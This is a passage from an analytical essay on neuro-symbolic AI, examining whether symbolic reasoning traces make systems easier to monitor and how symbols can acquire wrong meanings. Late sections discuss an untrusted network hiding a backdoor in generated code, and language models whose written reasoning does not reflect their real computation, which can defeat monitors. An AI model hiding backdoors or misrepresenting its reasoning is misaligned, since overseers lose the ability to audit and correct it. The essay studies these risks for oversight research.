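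Sutton objects mainly to the knowledge people build into a system. He thinks the contents of minds, including basic ideas such as space, objects and symmetry, are too complex to write down, so researchers should build in only methods that can discover them. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, a design that looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, so even his account allows a little built-in structure if it is general enough.

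It is less clear how far the lesson extends. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that computing power plus general methods keeps winning, but asks which problems this applies to. Sutton's examples all come with plenty of feedback. A game has a winner, and people can transcribe recordings and label photographs in large numbers. A configurator for a product that goes on sale next week has no such data. Language models are narrowing this gap, because a model trained on general text can use the product's manual, but someone still has to write the manual.

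### Hardware, money and skills

Deep learning's success in 2012 also changed where people put their effort. Belle and Marcus credit the rise of deep learning partly to graphics processors and large datasets, and add that being able to use large datasets encouraged people to collect more. Graphics processors do many identical multiplications at once, which suits neural networks. A typical rule engine gains much less from them because it keeps testing conditions and following different branches. Better results attracted money, which paid for better chips, better software and the training of more specialists, and these improved results further.

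A process like this, which economists call path dependence, can keep an approach in the lead even if a neglected alternative would do as well with the same support. It would explain why few people work on symbolic-first systems, but it would not show that such systems are worse.

But path dependence is a weak explanation of how neural networks took the lead. In the 1980s symbolic AI had the advantage. Companies sold computers designed for Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and fear of Japanese competition brought in large amounts of American funding. Cyc began in an industry consortium formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. The neural network that won in 2012 ran on two graphics cards made for video games, and most of the special hardware and money for neural networks arrived after they had overtaken symbolic AI.

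Path dependence is a more convincing explanation for the years since then. Liu notes that training one large neural network can cost about $100 million, half of what he estimates Cyc cost over 40 years. Nobody appears to have spent comparable sums on a system that learns its rules, so the limits of such systems at that scale are unknown. Secrecy also kept people away from Cyc, the largest symbolic project. Marcus considers its proprietary status its biggest problem from an academic point of view. Cycorp released a small public version in 2001 but withdrew it in 2017, while anyone with a graphics card could download a neural network and improve it.

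### What applies to learned structure

Cyc was a test of hand-written knowledge. Lenat rejected learning from scratch because he believed that a system can learn only things close to what it already knows. His slow progress therefore isn't evidence against DreamCoder, which builds its own library of functions, or PoE-World, where a language model writes the rules. The time Cyc took to find proofs is more relevant to these systems, because searching 30 million statements in an expressive logic takes as long whether people or machines wrote the statements.

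Maintenance is a problem mostly for hand-written rules. When products change, a learning algorithm can fit new rules to new examples, if there are any. But learned rules can depend on one another just as XCON's did, and engineers can't ask the author why a rule is there, because no person wrote it.

Perception is hard for learned rules if they have to work directly on pixels or sound. A symbolic-first system can avoid this problem by giving that job to a neural network, as the car does with its camera, but the rules then receive only what the list of symbols can express. Suppose a man at the kerb is looking at his phone and has started to lean forward. The car's network might report a probability of 0.9 for `pedestrian`, but there is no symbol for the phone or the lean. A network trained end to end to drive could use both details without anybody having named them. Adding symbols helps, but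 someone has to think of them or find a way to learn them.

The bitter lesson also applies in part. Sutton recommends methods that can make discoveries themselves, as structure-learning methods do, but most of these start from a vocabulary that people chose, and PoE-World depended on hand-corrected object positions. Structure-learning methods may also gain less from faster computers. Going from seven to eight variables multiplies the number of possible Bayesian networks by about 700, so a computer 700 times as fast would let an exhaustive search handle just one more variable. Better search methods avoid most of that work, and a language model that proposes good rules can avoid even more. But this relies on a large neural network, whose training did benefit from scale.

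Path dependence affects both hand-written and learned rules, and is not an objection to either. The strongest objections to learned structure are therefore the limits of a fixed vocabulary and the computation needed to search for rules and reason with them.

### The claim of vindication

Some advocates think symbolic AI has already returned. Marcus argued this in a 2025 post, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, which refers to language models from OpenAI and xAI. Belle and Marcus make a version of this argument in their paper, noting that language models now routinely write code and run it in an interpreter, which is a symbolic program. They argue that because companies don't always acknowledge this, people credit the networks with reasoning abilities that partly come from the tools. They also count AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as neuro-symbolic successes.

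The argument has some force against the view that bigger networks alone would be enough. A language model can easily get a long multiplication wrong, while an interpreter performs it exactly. Belle and Marcus give the example of the distance from Chicago to Tokyo. A model that answers from memory may be wrong, but one connected to the calculation service Wolfram Alpha can turn the question into a query and get the right figure.

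Critics can reply that these systems are neural-first, because the language model still writes the final answer, as it does when it calls a calculator. Their success therefore supports combining networks with symbols, but it doesn't show that explicit rules should produce the answer. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry are better evidence for that, although they work in mathematics, where a program can check every step.

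Belle and Marcus also define neuro-symbolic AI very broadly. They consider AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, neuro-symbolic in spirit because its design includes geometric constraints. By that standard, the image network of 2012 might qualify too, since convolution is also a built-in constraint. If nearly every successful network is partly symbolic, the success of networks is no longer evidence against the theory.

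Their stronger claim is that reliable logical reasoning requires a solver separate from the language model. Language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad without a symbolic prover, which is evidence against this. The use of code interpreters doesn't contradict Sutton either, because an interpreter is a general tool that contains no knowledge of chess, grammar or traffic. A model can learn to use it, and it becomes more useful as computing gets cheaper.

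## What an explicit reasoning trace shows and what it leaves out

Advocates of explicit rules don't rely only on claims about performance. They also argue that a symbolic-first system is easier to monitor than a neural network doing the same job, because people or other programs can read its steps and stop a mistake in time. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The trace contains the steps that decided the output.
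2. The symbols in the trace mean what their names say.
3. People can read the structure at the size the job requires.
4. A person or program that reads it catches errors that would otherwise slip through.
5. Such systems perform well enough for someone to build them.

The argument depends on all five. A trace that faithfully records `red_light` is misleading if the network uses that symbol for pedestrians, and a car with readable reasoning doesn't protect anyone if everyone buys a better-driving car whose reasoning can't be read.

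### Who makes the argument

Explicit reasoning traces date back to expert systems. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) gives the example of MYCIN, which could explain which rules had led to a diagnosis. The paper reviews 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain neural networks. Nearly half describe hybrid designs, whose reasoning is often reported to be traceable. However, the studies evaluate their explanations in very different ways, and few include tests with people.

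In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin makes a well-known case for the first and last premises, focusing on decisions in areas such as bail and medical care. A common way to explain a black box is to build a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin points out that the imitation must be wrong in places, since a perfect one could replace the original. If people can read the model itself, they see what it computes. She also argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past crimes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions without proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

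The pixels of a camera image are not meaningful features, so this argument supports the driving system less strongly. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image recognition without losing accuracy, but she finds interpretability much harder to define there.

In *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) propose formal logic as a common language between people and networks. A user could ask a trained network, in logic, whether people with the same level of risk get the same outcome regardless of group. If they don't, the user could add a constraint and retrain the network. This may well make the network fairer, but it reveals little about how the network reasons. The network still computes the output, and the answer to a query measures how well a formula fits the network's behaviour, not a step in its reasoning.

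*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) presents the most recent version, which concerns language models that act on people's behalf. Yang defines generative interpretability as a property of a model's architecture. While the model computes an answer, it exposes intermediate checkpoints that are "semantically meaningful to humans natively" and "causally intervenable by construction". The first condition means that each checkpoint stands for a concept people understand, and that they don't need a separate tool to identify it. The second means that later steps depend on the checkpoint, so changing its value affects them. In Yang's example, a customer-service system exposes the amount of a refund before paying it, so that the company can check and correct the amount.

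Yang argues that auditing a language model requires several readable checkpoints before the answer, because analysis after the answer comes too late to prevent harm and a single checkpoint can't show which of several steps went wrong. But Yang also thinks it would be too demanding to require every part of a network to be readable, because networks store far more concepts than they have dimensions to keep them apart. Yang therefore deliberately leaves the computation between checkpoints opaque. Yang's model case is NLProlog, a system that builds proofs from text. Its proof steps are visible, but a network produces the scores used to decide whether two phrases are similar enough to count as a match.

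### What the car's trace shows

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, but the car's network gives `pedestrian` a probability of only 0.2 and `red_light` 0.1, and the car drives on. An engineer who reads the trace afterwards can answer only some questions about what happened.

| Question | Answer from the trace |
|---|---|
| What did the rule receive? | 0.1 for `red_light` and 0.2 for `pedestrian` |
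| How did that lead to the decision? | The probability of stopping was 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the car proceeded |
| Would a better reading have helped? | Yes: with 0.9 for `pedestrian`, the probability would have been 0.91 |
| Why did the network report only 0.2? | None |
| What else was in the picture? | None, unless there is a symbol for it |

The first premise is therefore true of the symbolic step but not of the whole system. To find out why the network output 0.2, Marra and colleagues suggest methods that researchers also use on ordinary networks, such as tracing the network's internal circuits. Researchers still need these methods with the symbolic design, but they can apply them to a narrower question.

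Even a partial trace is more reliable than a second model built to imitate the first. COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts, predicts whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. The car's trace doesn't have this problem, because the rule did use the 0.2.

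Readable rules can also show what a system leaves out. The COMPAS score doesn't depend on how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If COMPAS were a short list of rules, they could see the omission at once. Anyone who reads the car's stopping rule can see that it has no condition for an ambulance.

How much a trace explains depends on how much of the task the symbolic part handles. The car's rule is a single "or", and almost all of the difficulty is in recognising the pedestrian. In *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied a puzzle in which the rules handle more of the task. A network labels each cell of a five-by-five grid as empty, a ghost, the player or a flag, and a program then finds the length of the shortest path from the player to the flag that avoids the ghosts.

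Removing the ghosts one at a time can help explain why the path isn't shorter. If the path stays the same length without a ghost, that ghost can be left out of the explanation. Paul and colleagues used a solver to find the smallest sufficient set of cells, which on average contained about 18% of the grid, or four or five cells out of 25. When they treated the system as a black box and applied SHAP, a standard explanation method, the explanations were scattered over all the cells.

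They then explained the network's label for each chosen cell by finding pixels that guarantee the label whatever the other pixels are. These explanations averaged about 1,600 of the image's 10,000 pixels. Nearly all of that narrowing came from the symbolic part, since the chosen cells contain only about 1,800 pixels and the second step removed about a tenth of them. The method also requires the network to read each input separately, as it does with the grid cells. The car's network takes both of its readings from the same image, so the method would not apply to it directly.

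### The record of a fatal crash

A fatal crash shows how useful a record of labels can be. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) investigates how an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber's software labelled objects and applied a fixed assumption about how each kind would move, though it was not a neuro-symbolic research system.

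The car's radar detected the woman, Elaine Herzberg, almost six seconds before the impact. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system could classify something as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, and Herzberg was not near one. It labelled her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along the next lane in the car's direction, and that an unknown object would stay still. Whenever the label changed, the system also treated her as a new object, so it couldn't use her earlier movements to predict her path.

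This is a far better explanation than a list of activations would have been. It identifies a missing label, two wrong assumptions and a fault in the tracking, all of which engineers can fix. It doesn't explain why the classifier kept switching between the labels it did have. A fault that people can read may also still not be found before an accident. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". That gap was simple enough to state in one sentence, but the car was still on the road with it.

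### Correcting a symbol by hand

If an engineer changes `pedestrian` from 0.2 to 1, the probability of stopping rises from 0.28 to 1. The effect is certain because the rule gets information about pedestrians only from this value. The effect of changing an activation in an ordinary network is much less predictable. Yang cites experiments in which such changes did not reliably correct a language model's answers, even when the model's internal representations contained the right information.

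Marra and colleagues add that developers can train the network further on the corrections, so that it doesn't repeat the mistake on similar images. Without that training, the correction applies only to one frame, and the network may output 0.2 again on the next.

The person making the correction also has to know the right value in time. A clerk can compare the amount with the receipt before issuing a refund. A passenger who notices that the car has failed to detect a pedestrian has little time and would do better to brake than to edit a symbol. Manual correction therefore suits slow decisions with an obvious checkpoint, while fast ones need an automatic check.

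### Blocking an action

A shield is such a check, but an ordinary one relies on the same readings as the rule, so it would miss the pedestrian too. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the network output a set of possible situations instead of its single best guess. The method uses test images to make the set large enough to contain the true situation with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every situation in the set. If the set includes both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", the car may not proceed.

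The 95% holds only if the images on the road are like the test images. A new driving policy can break this condition by taking the car into different situations, as Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. Their shield instead uses the network's error rates in each situation, which don't depend on how often that situation occurs. They estimate these rates as ranges because a limited number of tests can't give exact figures.

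One of their examples works for the car. Suppose the shield starts with a probability of between 0.4 and 0.6 that the road is clear, and the network then reports that it is. In tests, the network gave this report on 70–90% of clear roads and 20–40% of roads with a pedestrian. In the worst case, the new probability of a clear road is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and in the best case it is about 0.87. If the shield requires at least 0.6, it blocks the car from proceeding, because the worst case falls short.

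The guarantee weakens as the drive goes on. If every permitted action is safe with a probability of at least 0.99, the guaranteed probability of getting through 100 decisions safely is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A car that makes ten decisions a second would make that many in ten seconds. Scarbro and Mangal stress that the true probability may be much higher, but the shield doesn't guarantee that. Their full method was practical for the test problems with 16 and 50 possible states, but too slow for the two with 82 and 344. A faster version based on sampling could handle all four, but without the same guarantee.

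A cautious shield can also leave a car with no permitted action, for example when a pedestrian is ahead and a lorry is close behind. Scarbro and colleagues call this a stuck state. They suggest ending autonomous control at that point, which assumes that a person is ready to take over.

Shields are a good argument for including some explicit structure in a system, but a weaker argument for having that structure compute the output, because they also work on end-to-end networks.

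### Checking a program once or a network every time

As with AlphaProof's tactics, a trace may not show why a network preferred one option to another, and even the developers may not know. AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol astonished experts. Stan and colleagues recount that David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, had "no insight" into the choice until a much later analysis.

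One way around this is to use the network to write the program but not to run it. Skalse (2023), in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, compares the idea to a mathematical proof, which people can check without trusting the mathematician. For instance, a language model could write a medical expert system, and people could then verify that no input would make the system recommend homeopathy. Nobody can be that sure about the language model itself, because it accepts too many inputs to test.

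An engineer can check the car's stopping rule in the same way. Its two yes/no symbols have only four combinations, so it is quick to confirm that the car never proceeds when `pedestrian` is true. For the car whose network picks a rule for each camera frame, every rule on the list must pass this check. In both cars, the check guarantees only how the car responds to the symbol, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian the network fails to report.

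In the comments below the proposal, a reader called Beren objected that writing a readable program with general intelligence is probably much harder than training a network to have it. Brains and neural networks are the only examples of intelligence we have, and both are messy. Skalse agreed that it is probably harder, but replied that if no readable program can do a job, nobody will be able to fully explain a network that does it either. This is only a partial answer, because a readable program might exist and still be too hard to find, and researchers can learn something useful about a network without understanding all of it.

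Another commenter doubted that a stack of special-purpose rules would be more robust than a network on tasks with many edge cases, such as paraphrasing. Readable rules would help people understand a failure, but only after it had happened. Skalse answered that the main trouble with expert systems was the work of writing them, which language models could do. But having language models write the rules doesn't remove the kind of dependencies between rules that made XCON hard to maintain.

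The most serious objection is that an untrusted network might hide a backdoor in the program it writes. For example, a program for approving expenses could contain a line that approves every claim from one particular account. Someone auditing the program in advance would spot that line in a ten-line program but could easily miss it in one of 4,000 lines, the length of PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge. Skalse concedes that the method works only if people can get the network to write code without backdoors they can't detect.

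If the program has to keep a network for part of the job, as Stockfish does, people can audit only the rest in advance.

### The written reasoning of language models

In the car, the rule computes the action from the listed probabilities and nothing else. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a trace in ordinary English, but the answer can depend on internal computation that never appears in the text as well as on the written steps. A model could write that the road is clear because the light is green, when it actually reached that conclusion because the car in front was moving.

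Yang cites research showing that the written steps don't always reflect the computation behind them, so editing them is an unreliable way to correct an answer. A monitor can still read the text and reject a suspicious plan, but it can't tell which part of the computation produced it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so there may be no text to check.

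Some of this uncertainty also applies to symbolic-first systems that use a language model as a component, such as RLIE and Logic-LM. The reason the model gives for its judgment of a headline or its translation of a question may not be the real one.

Written reasoning does have one advantage over the car's trace, in that it isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary. A language model could write that the man at the kerb is leaning forward, and a monitor could act on that even if it hadn't influenced the model's decision.

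## Whether the symbols mean what their names say

The car's trace correctly shows that the rule used the value of `pedestrian`, but not whether that value has anything to do with pedestrians. The second premise of the argument for easier monitoring is that it does, and people have doubted this premise for almost as long as AI programs have had symbols with English names.

### Names and random strings

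McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned his colleagues about "wishful mnemonics", impressive names for parts of a program when nobody has shown that those parts do what the names suggest. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* gives the examples UNDERSTAND, GOAL and BELIEVE. A programmer who writes a routine called UNDERSTAND can easily start to think that the program understands.

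Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, uses a similar point to argue that symbolic models don't deserve their reputation for being interpretable. The example is a small causal graph. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The argument goes as follows:

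1. The calculations don't use the labels. The same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep.
2. If someone replaced every label with a random string, the model would therefore behave as before.
3. Interpreting a model means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. A neuron that reliably responds to trees is interpretable because we know that it detects trees.
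4. Since the labels don't settle this, interpreting a node means working out what it stands for without relying on its label.
5. That is the same problem as interpreting a neuron, and we are no better at solving it for nodes.

Wentworth adds that unnamed neurons may even have an advantage, because nobody looks at them and wrongly believes they know what they mean.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, since the driving program also behaved the same with `x17` in place of `pedestrian`. One reply to the rest is that engineers can give a symbol its meaning by design. For example, a car's `speed` variable means speed because somebody connected it to the speedometer. This works well for a system like XCON, whose symbols stood for parts on an order form. It works less well for large programs, where variables often stop matching what they are supposed to represent. It also doesn't help with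 `pedestrian`, because nobody knows how to write a pedestrian detector by hand.

Another reply is that the labels come with the data, which holds only if somebody measured the thing being labelled. A model fitted to a column of rain gauge readings is a model of rain, and deleting the column's heading loses real information. The car's recordings, however, contain images and actions but no column for pedestrians.

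Being able to follow a model's steps is also valuable, whatever its symbols mean. If researchers discovered that a neural network was doing inference on a large causal graph, that would be a big advance even if they didn't yet know what the nodes stood for. Someone who builds the graph directly knows this from the start. How useful that knowledge is depends partly on the number of nodes.

The last step of the argument is also too strong, because a name tells people what to test. An engineer can check whether `pedestrian` detects pedestrians by comparing its output with the labels on a few hundred images. With an unnamed neuron, the engineer first has to guess what it detects. But somebody still has to run the test, and symbols often fail such tests.

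### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a network learns the wrong meanings for symbols but the system still gives the right final answers. The car's rule allows many such shortcuts if developers train the network only on whether the car should stop.

There are four possible scenes: neither a pedestrian nor a red light, a pedestrian only, a red light only, and both. The network has to classify the first scene correctly, because "neither" is the only label that lets the car proceed. The other three scenes all call for a stop, so the network can give each of them any of those three labels and the car will still stop correctly. That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments with perfect accuracy, only one of which is intended. The table shows four of the 27.

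| True scene | Intended | Swapped | All red lights | All pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | pedestrian |
| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light | pedestrian |
| Both | both | both | red light | pedestrian |

More recordings of the same kind would not help, since all 27 assignments lead to the same action in every frame. In general, according to Marconato and colleagues, if M combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of assignments by M^M. Adding `stop_sign` to the rule as a third reason to stop would leave seven combinations that call for a stop, which gives 7^7, or 823,543, assignments. The training data can't rule out any of these, but many are so strange that a network would be unlikely to learn them.

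Only the intended assignment is left if each symbol depends solely on its own object, so that red lights can't affect `pedestrian` and pedestrians can't affect `red_light`. On an empty road the car has to proceed, so both symbols must be false when their objects are absent. If there is a pedestrian but no red light, `red_light` is false, so `pedestrian` must be true for the car to stop. By the same reasoning, `red_light` must be true when there is a red light.

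### What happens when the rule changes

A shortcut doesn't harm the car's driving as long as the rule and the kinds of scene stay the same. Marconato and colleagues consider reusing the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that lets the ambulance proceed in an emergency unless there is a pedestrian. If the network reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance drives on towards them, whereas if it reports red lights as pedestrians, the ambulance only waits at every red light.

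Of the 27 assignments, 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene. The others are safe because they make `pedestrian` true in both of the scenes that contain a pedestrian. Two of the three possible reports do this in each of those scenes, and the report for a red light alone can be any of the three, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 safe assignments.

Checking the rule would not reveal the problem. An engineer could prove that the ambulance never proceeds when `pedestrian` is true, and the proof would be correct.

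### How large the gap is in experiments

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) measured how often systems get the right answer with the wrong symbols. Their benchmark, rsbench, includes a task in which systems add handwritten digits, with each training pair containing either two even digits or two odd ones. In another task, systems decide whether images of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. A third uses computer-generated traffic scenes, with driving rules like those of the full driving task.

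The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed detections and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect. The first number in each cell is for the answers and the second is for the symbols.

| System | Addition | Shapes | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model, some symbols labelled | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
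| Ordinary neural network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 |
| Network built on CLIP | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 |

On the addition task, DeepProbLog got nearly all the answers right while misidentifying nearly all the digits. It used only about half of the ten digits. Its traces would have shown valid sums of digits that weren't in the images.

The last two systems have no named symbols, so the researchers searched their internal activations for each concept, using a method that adds some noise. Even so, DeepProbLog's symbols matched their names about as badly as the concepts recovered from the ordinary network. This is good evidence for Wentworth's view, at least for symbols that nobody has labelled. But the researchers chose these tasks because they allow shortcuts, so the results don't show how common shortcuts are elsewhere.

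Bortolotti and colleagues also tried the emergency rule on the traffic scenes. The score for answers fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks. The ordinary network did worst, falling from 0.93 to 0.47. The system built on CLIP, a large network pretrained on captioned images, fell only from 0.90 to 0.81.

CLIP's symbol scores in the table are low, even though pretraining should help with symbols too. Marconato and colleagues expect that a network has to tell basic colours and shapes apart to match huge numbers of images with captions, but they also cite studies in which such networks failed to identify simple visual concepts.

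Researchers have found similar problems outside image recognition. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which an agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before reaching a door. Since the order doesn't matter, the agent can learn to swap their names. This doesn't hurt its play in that game, but it can in another task that treats the two objects differently. Language models that write both the symbols and the program for a task can also reach high accuracy with symbols that don't match what they are supposed to describe.

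### When the answers determine the symbols

Some shortcuts come from the rule and others from gaps in the data. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, use a task in which the only training sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums are enough to identify the images of 0 and 1. But the system can read the images of 2, 3 and 4 correctly, as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get every sum right. One extra example, such as 0 + 2 = 2, would rule out the two wrong readings.

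Two theorems that Marconato and colleagues review generalize this. The first is that even unlimited training data can't guarantee that a network learns the right symbols if different combinations of symbols can lead to the same answer and the network is flexible enough to learn any assignment. Some network will get every answer right while its symbol error is infinite. The error is infinite only because the measure grows without limit as the probability the network gives to the true symbols approaches zero. The car, for example, could always decide correctly whether to stop while being completely confident in the wrong reason.

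The second theorem shows that if the intended assignment is the only one that fits, a system that reaches the best possible training score has learned the right meanings. This assumes that the image determines the true symbols, that the symbols determine the answer, and that the system can't improve its score by spreading probability across combinations of symbols that give different answers. DeepProbLog satisfies the last condition. The theorem lets developers look for shortcuts before training.

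The benchmark rsbench includes a program that counts the assignments that fit. For the rule "all three bits are 1", there are six, one for each order in which the network could list the bits. For the rule "an odd number of bits are 1", there are 24, because the network can also flip any two bits without changing the answer. With only one training example, the second rule allows 192.

Counting shortcuts gets hard for larger tasks. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) prove in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that even deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. They also provide a program that checks whether a given set of rules allows shortcuts.

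An easier test works for tasks that apply the same network to each object separately, as DeepProbLog does with digits. It looks only at cases where all the objects are the same, and a task passes if each object gives a different answer. Addition passes because two equal digits add up to 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, with a different total for each digit. The rule "exactly one of two bits is 1" fails because two 0s and two 1s give the same answer, so the network could read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 without getting any answer wrong.

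If a task passes, the symbols become more accurate as the answers do, but more slowly. With two objects, reducing the answer error by a factor of 100 reduces the limit on the symbol error by a factor of 10. This helps explain why DeepProbLog's digit reader could add longer numbers after training on all kinds of single-digit sums, but learned the wrong digits in rsbench.

### Remedies and their costs

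Any remedy has to supply information that the answers leave out. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) tests one kind of information, general knowledge about how concepts are related, and finds that it helps only where it resolves an ambiguity the answers leave open.

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols, but labelling every concept in every training frame of the full driving task would take around 340,000 yes/no labels. A few labels can be enough if the images of each concept look alike. For example, a sum of 10 fits nine pairs of digits, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1, but *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that one labelled image of each digit is enough to identify the right pair. Pedestrians vary much more in appearance than handwritten 7s do. In the survey by Marconato and colleagues,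 labelling removed all shortcuts in the simpler benchmarks, but neither labelling nor methods based on a few typical examples removed them all in the driving task. In the worst case, a flexible network could learn the labelled combinations correctly and still get the others wrong, so people would have to label every combination.

Takemura and colleagues work out how many labels are needed in a small example. Four images show the digits 0 to 3, once each, and the first and last add up to 3, as do the middle two. Eight assignments of digits to images fit these facts. Labelling the second image as a 1 means the third must be a 2, which leaves two assignments. (The paper says four, which would be right if two images could show the same digit.) In favourable cases like this, each label removes at least half of the remaining assignments, so the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm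 of the number of shortcuts. In unfavourable cases, people have to label every doubtful image.

Developers can also add a task or a constraint. Suppose they train the car's network on emergency drives as well as ordinary ones, and the car receives a signal when there is an emergency. The network must now report `pedestrian` correctly in every scene, which reduces the 27 assignments to four. The only doubt left is whether `red_light` is right when there is also a pedestrian. But the developers need recordings of emergencies, and it is often unclear which extra task would help. If the training sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, for example, also asking whether the first digit is larger isn't enough, because a network that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6 would still answer everything correctly. Developers also can't add constraints to every rule, since changing the rule for addition would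 make it a different operation.

A badly chosen constraint can itself create a shortcut. Takemura and Inoue describe a digit classifier that has no labelled 6s, only the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 upside down. The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, and so never learn to recognise a 6.

Restricting the architecture requires no labels in the addition task, because the digits arrive as separate images. In the car, making `pedestrian` depend only on pedestrians requires first finding them in the image. Developers could use an existing object detector, but it makes mistakes, and it probably learned from labelled images, so this remedy partly moves the labelling to the detector's training data.

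Some cheaper methods use no labels. In one, developers train a second network to redraw the image from the symbols, which it can't do if the first network uses the same symbol for pedestrians and red lights. But this method doesn't detect swapped symbols, because the second network could still redraw the image from them. Redrawing a whole street is also much harder than redrawing a digit.

### Flagging doubtful symbols

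If a shortcut can't be ruled out, the system should at least be unsure about the symbols it affects. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) explains why most systems aren't. They give each symbol a probability independent of the others, which leads them to commit to one of several equally good readings without evidence for it.

In the car example, suppose the training data can't settle whether an object is a pedestrian or a red light. A well-calibrated network would give each symbol a probability of 0.5. The rule would then give a probability of stopping of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, although the car should stop in either case. If the network gives one symbol a probability of 1 and the other 0, the rule gives 1, which is a better training score. Training therefore rewards the network for confidence that the data doesn't support.

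The method BEARS avoids this by training several networks and rewarding them for predicting different symbols while giving the same answers. One network might predict a pedestrian and another a red light. Both give stopping a probability of 1, so the average is also 1, but the average for each symbol is 0.5. If all the networks recognise green lights, the average for `green_light` stays close to 1 when the light is green. Five to ten networks are usually enough, according to Marconato and colleagues, though training them takes more computation than training one. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single network that fills in the symbols in several steps, so it can represent "one or the other, but not neither".

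A monitor can use these methods to identify which parts of a trace to distrust, though the methods don't correct any symbols. Developers can also use them to find where labels would be most useful, which reduced the number of labels needed in experiments with BEARS. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, since all of them may have learned the same shortcut.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

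Labelling is the main idea behind concept bottleneck models. One network scores named concepts in an image, such as black wings or medium size for a bird, and a second learned part, often a weighted sum, uses the scores to predict the species. Developers usually train these models on labels for both the concepts and the answers. As with the car's symbols, people can correct a concept by hand, such as by telling the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

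Because the model learns to use the concepts as well as recognise them, it can go wrong in more ways. A car trained without concept labels could learn to report `pedestrian` when the road is clear and to proceed whenever `pedestrian` is true. Marconato and colleagues call these joint reasoning shortcuts and note that they can vastly outnumber the ordinary kind. Labelling the concepts can make the model recognise them accurately, but it may still learn the wrong rule for using them.

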